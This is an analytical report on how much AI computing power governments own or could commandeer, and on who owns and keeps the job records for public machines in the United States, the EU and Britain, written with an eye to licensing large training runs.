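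The public share of computing power also depends on the numerical precision at which machines are rated. Epoch AI's totals use 8-bit speed. Frontier and Aurora are no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, so public machines make up a smaller share of these totals than of a 16-bit total. Pilz and colleagues find that the private share in their dataset rises from 80 to 85% when each machine is rated at its fastest precision.

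The agreement offers limited reassurance because both counts of public machines rely on announcements, so a classified machine would be missing from both. Sales data would include its chips if they came from one of the five manufacturers, but only as part of the unexplained 3.3 million. A government that secretly owned a million H100e would need more than a gigawatt of electricity, based on the power OpenAI's fleet uses, and about $35 billion of hardware at Colossus's cost per chip. That would be hard to hide in a budget. Hiding 50,000 H100e, slightly more than El Capitan has, would be much easier, and none of these datasets could rule it out.

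Better data on individual sites may narrow the range. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026. Satellite images show a building even if its owner does not want publicity, but they do not show who owns the chips inside.

### Public machines and the leading developers

A state training a frontier model would be competing with developers who mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five largest were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million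 because Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

The six public machines in the earlier table together have 118,000 H100e at 8-bit precision, about 7% of what OpenAI uses. El Capitan alone equals less than 3% of OpenAI's total. Even SpaceXAI had five times as much as the six machines combined.

This comparison understates how capable public machines are of a single training run. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its users, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments instead of final training runs. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs of the day required. In theory, a machine with 22% of the leader's speed would therefore have been fast enough for any of those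 runs.

That margin seems too generous for the newest models. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 3 (2025) at 4 × 10^26. At 16 bits and 34% utilisation, El Capitan could match GPT-4's total in 16 days but would need about ten months to match Grok 3's. A government with a machine of this class could pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but by then it would probably be a generation or more behind the leading developers.

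### Counting projects and money

Budgets are the other place to look for state compute. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed 185 projects as of its August 2026 update. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

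The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed money, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. The compilers warn in a footnote that the totals combine everything from announced plans and signals of government intent to signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. The totals therefore do not reliably show who owns the most compute. A minister's promise of $10 billion over a decade can count for as much as $10 billion of installed machines, and it is often unclear from the source documents which stage a sum has reached.

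Even when a budget is real, it is a poor guide to the number of chips. The index gives a budget of $3.54 billion for a government cloud in Abu Dhabi that Oracle operates, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is roughly $350,000 per H100e, ten times Colossus's hardware cost per H100e. The budget presumably covers many other things, such as years of services. Adastra2, an extension of a French public supercomputer, has a budget of €25 million in the index and 112 AMD chips that are each about as fast as an H100, or some $236,000 per H100e. Estimating either project's chips from its budget at Colossus's prices would give a number several times too high.

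Some entries have funding figures but no hardware to count. A planned AI centre in Galicia, Spain, has a total budget of $97.1 million, but the index has no figure for its chips or speed. A project at the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million within a $78 million partnership, and the compilers note that the larger sum is not the project's budget.

The list also includes models that a company trained on its own chips. South Korea's A.X K1 qualifies because the science ministry supported it, but SK Telecom, which led the project, bought the H200 chips itself.

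The index is more useful on who supplies the machines. More than three fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Outside China, a state that buys its own machines to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still depends on American chip makers. This matters for any licence that relies on control of the chip supply. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in August.

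### Counting sites that do not exist yet

The largest errors come from treating planned data centres as working ones. A popular chart on the data graphics website Voronoi (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates second only to the United States, with more than 23 million H100e but only about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as fast as about 120 H100s, whereas a Blackwell chip is about as fast as two and a half.

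The chart's numbers come from Epoch AI's dataset, according to Voronoi. The dataset includes planned sites as well as operating ones, and a few planned sites account for nearly all of the totals for the three countries ranked just below the United States.

| Country | Total in the chart | Planned sites in the dataset (H100e, planned year) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | over 23 million | Abu Dhabi campus (20 million, 2030); Stargate UAE phase 2 (2.5 million, 2029) |
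| Saudi Arabia | over 7 million | DataVolt phases 1 and 2 (0.5 million, 2028; 5.1 million, 2031); Humain phase 2 (1.5 million, 2030) |
| South Korea | about 5.1 million | One 3-gigawatt site (5.1 million, 2028) |

Nobody has counted chips for these sites, so Epoch AI's researchers estimated how much computing power each might hold from its promised electricity supply and the chips of its expected completion year. In their notes, they describe the result for Abu Dhabi as "a very rough estimate". The ratio of H100e to chips is strange because the planned sites add millions of H100e to the chart but often no chips. The chart also seems to count Stargate UAE twice, since it is part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

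In the chart, the top ten countries have a total of 79 million H100e, about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. This total is given as 79 exaflops in the accompanying text, but at roughly one petaflop per H100 at 16-bit precision, it should be about 79,000 exaflops.

Pilz and colleagues removed 113 planned machines before calculating any shares, and Epoch AI warns users that planned systems may change, but the chart evidently includes them. Counting planned systems raises the Gulf's total from a moderate amount of computing power to more than the whole world had in 2025. It is also unclear whether a state would own the finished Abu Dhabi campus. The dataset lists no owner for it, and G42, an Emirati company, is to build it and operate it with several American companies.

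Planned machines are still worth tracking because some of them get built. In July 2026 Air Street Press counted about 100,000 Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips in operation (about 5% of the total), 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million that had only been announced (80%). The total includes 110,000 chips for two machines, Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two would have about 275,000 H100e, more than all the known public machines together. The public share could rise quickly if they open as planned and turn out to belong to the government.

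### What a state could take over

In an emergency, a state might also use more computing power than it owns by commandeering private machines. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much the United States could gather by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the private sector's computing power and spent about the same share of national income on a national AI project as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

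They reach their estimate in two ways. First, they assume three years of spending at the Apollo rate, about $244 billion a year. If 80% of that buys hardware whose speed per dollar improves by 30% a year, a 100-day run would reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Second, they project Nvidia's sales to American buyers to the end of 2027 and assume that the project gets nearly all of those chips, which gives 27 million H100e. They put a 100-day run on these at 3 × 10^29 FLOP, although 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation give about 1.8 × 10^29. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, around 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3.

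Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity looks too low. They expect 27 million H100e to need 7.4 gigawatts, which they think the United States could supply at a single site. But OpenAI's fleet had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and at that rate 27 million would need 29 gigawatts. Two more years of the 40% annual efficiency gains they assume would reduce this to about 15 gigawatts, still twice their figure. The main cause is probably that they scale power down in line with the 40% utilisation, when a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws well over 40% of its peak power. The project might have to spread its chips over several sites, which would make a single training run slower or more complicated.

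They list other doubts themselves. A war over Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, might prompt such a project but would also cut off its supply of chips. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one, and extra money does little to shorten that time.

Their estimate most relevant to commandeering, given in a footnote, is that pooling the country's existing compute, with no extra spending, would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much as it had before. More recent figures suggest a similar increase. If the United States still hosts about 75% of the world's AI compute, as in Pilz and colleagues' data, it had between 9 and 12 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. That is 5 to 7 times OpenAI's fleet and more than a hundred times the 8-bit speed of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora combined. Those chips can't work as one machine, but if they could,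 they would perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five hours.

China's pool is smaller and less certain. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about how advanced AI might develop, projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI compute and combine it in a single national effort. Chinese companies officially bought chips equal to about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5% of the world total. Including smuggled chips, the total could be 1.3 to 2.6 million, or up to 13%. China would then have between three quarters and one and a half times as much compute as OpenAI.

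A takeover on this scale would be very hard to keep secret, because OpenAI's chips alone serve around a billion people, who would notice if the service slowed down or stopped. A government could take a tenth of the chips with much less disruption. In the United States that would still be around a million H100e, several times what all the known public machines have. The cloud companies would still record how those chips were used, but under orders from the government whose training run the licence was supposed to check.

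## Who owns the machines at United States national laboratories

El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together have about 113,000 H100e at 16 bits, more than half of the public computing power counted worldwide. The federal government owns all three machines and contractors run the laboratories that house them, an arrangement that dates back to the Manhattan Project. Since October 2025 the Department of Energy has been trying a different arrangement for some of its newest AI machines, in which companies provide part of the money and get part of the computing power in return. It is not always clear who owns the hardware under this arrangement.

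### The older model

The department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which houses Frontier. The University of Tennessee and the research non-profit Battelle set up the company for this purpose. A similar company, whose partners include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, runs Lawrence Livermore in California, which houses El Capitan.

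When a laboratory needs a new machine, it publishes its requirements, manufacturers bid, and the contractor signs a purchase agreement with the winner. The department reimburses the contractor. Under the department's standard laboratory contract, the government then owns the equipment and most of the records that the contractor produces. UT-Battelle therefore has little say over who may see Frontier's logs, even though it operates the machine.

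This puts a contractor in a weaker position than a cloud company, which has many customers and can afford to lose one that breaks the rules. A laboratory contractor usually has one main customer, which pays its costs, grades its work and decides whether to renew its contract. The contractor could refuse an unlawful order, and the law protects employees who report wrongdoing. But if the department itself wanted a large training run, the contractor would have no authority to show the logs to a foreign inspector.

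### Job records at Frontier and El Capitan

Frontier is for open science. Researchers apply for time in node-hours (one node running for one hour), and the department publishes the winners of its largest award programme. A scheduling program starts each job and records who submitted it, which project it belongs to, how many nodes it used and for how long. Oak Ridge staff can see these records for every user, and the department can ask for them.

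A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 53 million node-hours on Frontier at 34% utilisation, more than 60% of what the machine can supply in a year. A run of that size would be hard to keep secret, because many scientists would lose their time on the machine and would want to know why. This still falls well short of a check, because outsiders can't compare the published awards with the logs.

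El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that is responsible for nuclear warheads. Scientists used it for some open research during its first months. Livermore then moved it to a classified network, where it mainly simulates how warheads behave as they age. A smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, is for open science, according to MEA Tech Watch.

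El Capitan's scheduler keeps much the same records as Frontier's, but they are also on the classified network. Laboratory staff and NNSA officials can see them if they have the right clearance and a reason to look. The records would be sensitive even without weapons data, because the size and timing of jobs could give clues about which problems the weapons designers are working on. El Capitan's other users would notice a run of 10^26 FLOP, but nearly all of them hold clearances and could not talk about it.

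### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Secretary to identify computing resources for the programme, including the department's own machines, cloud systems and industry partners' resources. Lockwood, who quotes the order, reads it as an instruction to find existing computers rather than buy new ones. He also says that the programme started without new money and that $293 million announced for it in March 2026 came from other offices' research budgets. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

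More federal money seems to have followed in July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced over $5 billion in commitments (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That sum has to cover 278 research projects, among other things, and the largest machine the Department of Energy wants would cost more than all of it.

This helps explain why the Department of Energy turned to companies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines", or build them, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). By then the department had agreements with 24 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

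DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) set out the new model that October, shortly before the Genesis Mission. The department and a company both invest in a machine and share its computing power, which is meant to cut setup time from years to months. The first example was Lux, at Oak Ridge.

### Lux

Lux took longer than planned. The department expected it in early 2026, and an Oak Ridge official later gave July as the target. It entered the TOP500 in 14th place on 16 November 2026, with 221 petaflops on Linpack. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as live. That was about 13 months after the announcement, which is still quick for a public supercomputer.

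Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, said of Lux to GovCIO Media, "ORNL is not buying the system, but we are leasing it." She said the laboratory operates the machine and provides the data, space, power and cooling, but she did not name the legal owner. AMD, which makes the chips and is investing alongside the Department of Energy, is the most likely owner, but it could also be a finance company or HPE, the system's manufacturer.

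The OLCF, Oak Ridge's computing centre, announced in *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) that Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, which might have given Oracle a role in running the machine. Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. The OLCF now says that it operates Lux on the department's behalf, as it did with earlier machines.

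Under the published terms, half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year goes to the Genesis Mission. Public and private partners pay for the other half, at the department's rate for users who want to keep their results private. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer some to new partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 nodes for 18 days. A customer may spread its hours over many small jobs or use nearly the whole machine at once.

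The sizes matter for a licence. Lux has just over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips (Lockwood's early notes give 10,000). Each does about 5 petaflops at 8 bits, so the machine has around 10,000 H100e. If it did nothing else, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 170 days, just inside six months, at 8-bit precision and 34% utilisation. But either half would produce only about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a full year. The smallest purchase would produce a tenth of that, about 40% of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

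On the paid half, Oak Ridge has the role that licensing proposals usually give to a cloud company, since it knows the customer, runs the scheduler and could stop a job that grew too large. On the Genesis half, the user and the operator both answer to the Energy Department. AMD would know about its own jobs and its partners' purchases, but the published terms don't give it access to the government's job records.

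### Equinox and Solstice

The department announced two much larger deals a day after Lux, both at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Equinox would have 10,000 Nvidia chips and Solstice 100,000, according to *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, from ALCF, the laboratory's computing centre. The department, Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle would share the investment and the computing power, but the announcement does not state each partner's share of either. The department gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*.

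Sources differ on which chips Solstice will use. The October 2025 announcement lists 100,000 Blackwells, while NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, from May 2026, lists 100,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin. The later version is very probably right, because it comes from the supplier and matches the performance figure. Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, gave Solstice's speed as 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip. That is NVIDIA's rating for a Rubin chip on 4-bit numbers, and two and a half times its highest rating for a Blackwell in the same format. The plan seems to have changed as the project slipped. Equinox is still due to get Blackwells.

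Switching from Blackwell to Rubin chips would raise Solstice's capacity from about 250,000 H100e to about 880,000. NVIDIA rates Rubin at about 17.5 petaflops at 8 bits, nearly nine times an H100, and Solstice would have 100,000 of these chips. The higher figure is more than four times the total for all known public machines and about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 34% utilisation, Solstice could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days at 8-bit precision, or eight to nine days at 16-bit.

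Neither machine was running in late 2026, as far as public sources show. NVIDIA said in May that Equinox was "being stood up now", which may have meant that preparations had begun. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, from around the middle of the year, describes both machines as "in the planning stages", and ALCF's *Genesis Mission* also puts them at an early stage of development. Argonne is a better source than NVIDIA on what is in its own building, and Amir's article from November calls Lux the first Genesis supercomputer to go live. Equinox had evidently missed its delivery date in the first half of 2026.

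The ownership of Solstice was probably still undecided in July 2026, when Argonne published a request for information about a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center" with 100,000 GPUs. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that NVIDIA had agreed to supply the chips and that Argonne wanted private investors to finance much of the infrastructure. The first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The centre is very likely the same project as Solstice, because it has the same size, site and chip supplier. If the machine already had an owner, Argonne would probably not have needed to ask industry how to pay for it.

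Investors would presumably want something in return. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the laboratory also asked to hear from organisations that might "use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve" computing capacity. No source gives the size of a commercial share. If companies had half of Solstice, as on Lux, their share could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days at 8-bit precision. Buck, however, described the machine as "dedicated to science".

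It is also unclear who would operate the two machines. Lockwood thought Oracle might install Equinox in Argonne's data centre as a "Dedicated Region", a product in which Oracle runs its cloud equipment in a customer's building. Oracle would then hold much the same usage records as an ordinary cloud company. Lockwood was guessing, and his similar prediction for Lux was wrong. Oracle was still listed as a partner at Argonne in mid-2026.

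The department does not seem to want Solstice to compete with the leading developers. Gil said in December 2026 that the laboratories would adapt existing AI models to scientific work instead of building leading models on their own, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). But other governments would care about a machine that can pass the threshold in days, whatever its owners plan to use it for.

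### Discovery, Mission and Vision

The department has kept the older model for its next large scientific machines. HPE will build Discovery, the successor to Frontier, with AMD's MI430X chips, and it is due at Oak Ridge in 2028. The department's release places Discovery under "the traditional procurement model", so it should belong to the government, with UT-Battelle or its successor as operator. An early Tom's Hardware article, *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reported that companies would pay for the hardware of both Discovery and Lux and share the computing power, but the release applies those terms only to Lux.

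The weapons laboratories are also getting new machines. NNSA (2026) announced that HPE would build two, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos in New Mexico using Vera Rubin hardware, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. According to FedScoop, Mission will do classified work for the programme that simulates nuclear weapons. Vision will follow Venado, a Los Alamos machine for unclassified research.

NNSA calls the project a partnership but describes only joint design work with HPE and NVIDIA. It mentions no private investment or commercial share of the capacity, so the two machines are probably ordinary purchases. It has not published chip counts for either machine, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether they could reach 10^26 FLOP within six months. At 8-bit precision, a little over 1,000 Rubin chips would be enough.

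An unclassified machine can later be moved to a classified network. Los Alamos did this with Venado in 2025 to run OpenAI's models on weapons research. An inspector with access to Venado's job records would have lost that access then, even though the hardware had not changed.

### Government-only clouds and data centres on federal land

The government also rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which run cloud regions (groups of data centres) for public agencies. Some of these regions are for secret and top-secret data and are cut off from the internet. Each company owns the chips in its regions, and its staff operate them, with security clearances where necessary.

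Company-owned clouds for government customers could become larger than anything the laboratories own. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for American government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, that would support about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. This estimate is rough, since Amazon may take years to build the full capacity and may use some of it for ordinary computing, but even a fifth of that total would exceed the known public machines combined.

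The Genesis Mission also uses commercial clouds. As part of the Argonne deal, Oracle promised the department immediate access to Blackwell chips and to Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Microsoft has offered researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, according to Burt. At around $2.50 an hour for each H100, that would pay for about 600 H100s running continuously over that period. According to EconoTimes, 70 partners have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other help.

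In July 2025 the department picked four of its sites for private data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A developer would lease the land, put up the building and find customers, who might have no connection to the government. For a licensing regime, such a site would be an ordinary commercial data centre with the government as landlord, though it could be mistaken for a state computer on a map.

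### Where a company could check

The table shows which of these arrangements leave a company with the usage records and the power to stop a job.

| Machine or arrangement | Owner of the hardware | Holder of the job records | Company able to check the government's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, El Capitan, Discovery (planned) | Energy Department | Laboratory contractor | None |
| Mission, Vision (planned) | Probably the government | Laboratory contractor | None |
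| Lux | Not disclosed; Oak Ridge leases it | Laboratory contractor | None |
| Equinox, Solstice (planned) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Oracle or another partner, if it operates them |
| Government-only clouds | Cloud company | Cloud company | The cloud company, within secrecy rules |
| Private data centres on federal land | Developer or tenant | Developer or tenant | The developer or tenant |

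Lux could move up slightly on this scale without a change of operator. Whoever leases it to Oak Ridge could make regular reports of total chip-hours a condition of the lease. These would show how much computing the government had done, but not what it was for, and the laboratory would still produce the figures. The lessor could compare them with the machine's electricity use if the contract gave it access to the meter. No such terms have been made public.

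For a government-only cloud, Amazon would have the usage records and could report a very large job to an American regulator with security-cleared staff. It could not lawfully tell a foreign inspector about classified work, and sometimes it might not even be free to confirm that an agency was a customer. Amazon also has good reason to give its government customers the benefit of the doubt, because it expects to earn back $50 billion of investment from them.

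## Who owns Europe's and Britain's public AI machines

Germany houses and operates the JUPITER supercomputer and pays half its costs, but the machine belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body in Luxembourg through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together. The owner and operator are more clearly separate than at an American national laboratory, where the operator is a contractor that depends on the Energy Department. A university runs Britain's largest public AI machine. Companies would own most or all of the much larger sites that the EU is now planning.

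### How EuroHPC JU works

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gave EuroHPC JU legal personality, so it can own property and go to court. Its members are the EU, the participating states and two industry and research associations. The EU may contribute up to €4.12 billion, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the EU's ceiling to this amount from €3.08 billion.

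Who legally owns a machine depends on its type. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) made machines designed mainly for AI a separate type.

| Type of machine | Legal owner | Most the EU can pay | Most computing time the EU can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (exascale or faster) | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
| AI-optimised | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and running costs | 50% |
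| Mid-range | EuroHPC JU and the host's public authorities, jointly | 35% of purchase and running costs | 35% |
| Industrial | EuroHPC JU, alone or with a group of companies | 35% of purchase costs | 35% |

The EU's share of the computing time is proportional to its share of the cost. The host country, or the group of countries that paid with it, gets the rest.

A computing centre in an EU member state, called the hosting entity, operates each EuroHPC JU machine under a hosting agreement. The centre must have a certified audit procedure that covers running costs and users' computing time. By 31 January each year it must send EuroHPC JU's governing board an audit report and data on the machine's use in the previous year. The regulation's preamble also provides for the European Commission, the EU's Court of Auditors and its anti-fraud office to have access to information and premises when they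 investigate EuroHPC JU's contracts. These bodies look for misspent money, but their access means that people from outside the host country already have a legal way to enter the building.

Ownership can change during a machine's life. The host takes over EuroHPC JU's share of a mid-range machine once the machine has fully depreciated. EuroHPC JU can transfer or sell a high-end or AI-optimised machine five years or more after it passes its acceptance test. JUPITER could therefore become German property in the early 2030s. Any inspection agreement that EuroHPC JU signs would need to bind the next owner too.

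### What users must disclose

Public bodies, many small firms and companies with certain EU research grants get free time from the EU's share. Experts generally review the proposals and choose the best. Companies can also buy time for commercial work at market prices, up to 20% of the EU's share. On machines for AI, applicants must be developing "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values.

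EU open science rules require most users of EuroHPC machines to share their project results, though small firms working on private innovations are exempt. The regulation does not require users to report the total FLOP of a training run or publish their job records.

Some projects can also bypass the normal review. The governing board can set special rules for projects it considers strategic, and EuroHPC JU's director must grant direct access when the EU asks for it in an emergency or in cases the EU considers essential for its "security and defence". Until January 2026 the regulation also required use of the machines to "focus on civilian applications", but the latest amendment deleted those words. This may change little in practice, because the defence exception dates from 2021. But European governments can no longer cite the civilian clause when they tell other states what the machines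 are for.

### JUPITER

The purchase contract for JUPITER was expected to be worth €273 million, including delivery, installation and maintenance, according to EuroHPC JU (2023). That is about €11,600 for each of JUPITER's 23,536 Nvidia chips, around a third of Colossus's hardware cost per chip. The more often quoted figure of €500 million also covers the data centre, operation and several years of electricity, according to heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*.

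The EU pays half of JUPITER's cost, and the German research ministry and the science ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of a research centre that belongs to the federal and state governments, operates the machine. EuroHPC JU and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, jointly allocate time on it. EuroHPC JU chose 15 of the more than 30 projects that had early access before the machine opened in September 2025.

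The EU and Germany could each complete a run of 10^26 FLOP using only their own half of JUPITER. At 34% utilisation, this would take about 146 days at 8-bit precision or 292 days at 16-bit. Commercial customers can together use at most a tenth of the machine, which would produce about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a full year at 8-bit precision, so they could not complete such a run in that time.

The EU's peer-review rules apply to its half. Germany has its own procedures for the other half, where scientists also review proposals. Both partners would be able to see a very large run in either half, because they share an operator and an annual audit.

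### AI factories

An "AI factory" is a public computing service for AI developers, built around a supercomputer and its support staff. EuroHPC JU counts 19 of them in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. The number of AI factories is a poor guide to the number of machines, because a factory can use an existing supercomputer. JUPITER has its own AI factory, with about €55 million in funding, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe’s AI Booster*.

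Other AI factories will get new hardware. For the Dutch AI factory, EuroHPC JU (2026) sought bids for a machine that it will own and a foundation of Dutch research organisations will manage. Bids were due by the end of April 2026, so this machine should not yet be counted as working compute.

*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, July 2026) reported that 12 machines were already deployed, and called two of them, JUPITER and France's Alice Recoque, Europe's first exascale systems. But JUPITER was the only European machine to reach one exaflop in the November 2026 TOP500 list. Alice Recoque may still have been incomplete, or its operators may not have submitted a full result.

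The Council of the EU expects even the most advanced AI factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It created a separate programme for larger models.

### The planned gigafactories

In early December 2026 no AI gigafactory was operating, and EuroHPC JU had not selected any of the seven sites. It had opened the competition on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids by then is weak evidence that companies lacked interest, because bidders for large contracts rarely submit three weeks early.

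A second delay came when member states needed more time to approve their budgets, so bids for the first group of sites are now due on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the second group stayed at 3 December. EuroHPC JU originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to open within 18 months, which would mean the second half of 2028 for most of them.

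The first group has four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each, and the second has three large sites with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). These figures appear to be targets for a later phase. Quartz (2026) reports that a site needs only as many leading chips in the first phase as Europe's most powerful AI facility has now, and three or four times as many in the second phase. That implies about 25,000 chips per site at first, roughly as many as JUPITER has.

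| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at all seven sites | about 175,000 | 600,000 |
| H100e if all are Blackwells | about 440,000 | 1.5 million |
| EU funding | €1 billion, committed | €4 billion, not yet agreed |

Even the first phase would have about twice the computing power of all known public machines combined. A single site with 25,000 Blackwell GPUs could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks at 8-bit precision. The second phase would have slightly less computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but would arrive several years later.

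The advertised total of about €30 billion is mostly a forecast. DW (2026) divides it into €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), only €1 billion of the EU's money is certain, because the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have not yet agreed. Eighteen countries have signed up to match the EU's funding. Agence Europe reports that France, for example, has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from a site on its territory.

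### Who would own the gigafactories' chips

The 2026 regulation allowed EuroHPC JU either to pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure and own that part for at least five years, or to commit to buying computing time of the same value. The tender uses the second option, and Open Future quotes the tender as describing public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer".

The chips would therefore belong to the winning consortia, or to whoever finances them. But a consortium can include public bodies, so a state might own part of a site through one of them. An existing AI factory can also expand into a gigafactory, and EuroHPC JU would then presumably keep the part it had already paid for.

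This arrangement would suit a licensing regime better than direct public ownership does. A company or company-led group would operate the site, with the government as one of several customers, so the operator could check runs much as an ordinary cloud company would. A public governance body made up of the Commission and the states funding the site would also have to approve any change of control and some agreements with foreign customers.

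But the annual audit report would only be required to cover the EU's own computing time, which is probably a small part of the total. Large cloud companies may take much of the rest. According to Open Future, the tender lets them be anchor customers and keep operational autonomy over the services they provide to their own users. An inspector checking what those users run might have to ask Amazon or Microsoft instead of the gigafactory's operator.

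### Isambard-AI

Britain joined EuroHPC JU in 2024, but only EU member states can host the JU's machines, so British public supercomputers are national projects. The government chose the University of Bristol to host Isambard-AI in September 2023 and announced £225 million for it two months later. The money came from the science ministry through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. HPE built the machine. The first part, with 168 chips, opened in 2024, and the rest opened in July 2025.

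The University of Bristol operates it through the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. The university very probably legally owns it too, since an institution that buys equipment with a UKRI grant normally owns that equipment.

The University of Bristol, which operates Isambard-AI, is legally an independent charity, like other British universities. It has its own governing council and could refuse a minister's request to alter job records. It is therefore more independent than the contractor at an American weapons laboratory. But the government paid for the machine and decides how most of its time is allocated. In 2023 the government promised priority access to the team that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. If that institute trained a large model, the university would have to check the work of the government that funds its machine.

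### The AI Research Resource and its targets

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British programme that gives researchers and companies time on public AI machines. It began with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at the University of Cambridge. Dawn has 1,024 of the Intel GPUs used in Aurora, or fewer than 900 H100e at 16-bit precision, so Isambard-AI provided about 86% of AIRR's initial computing power.

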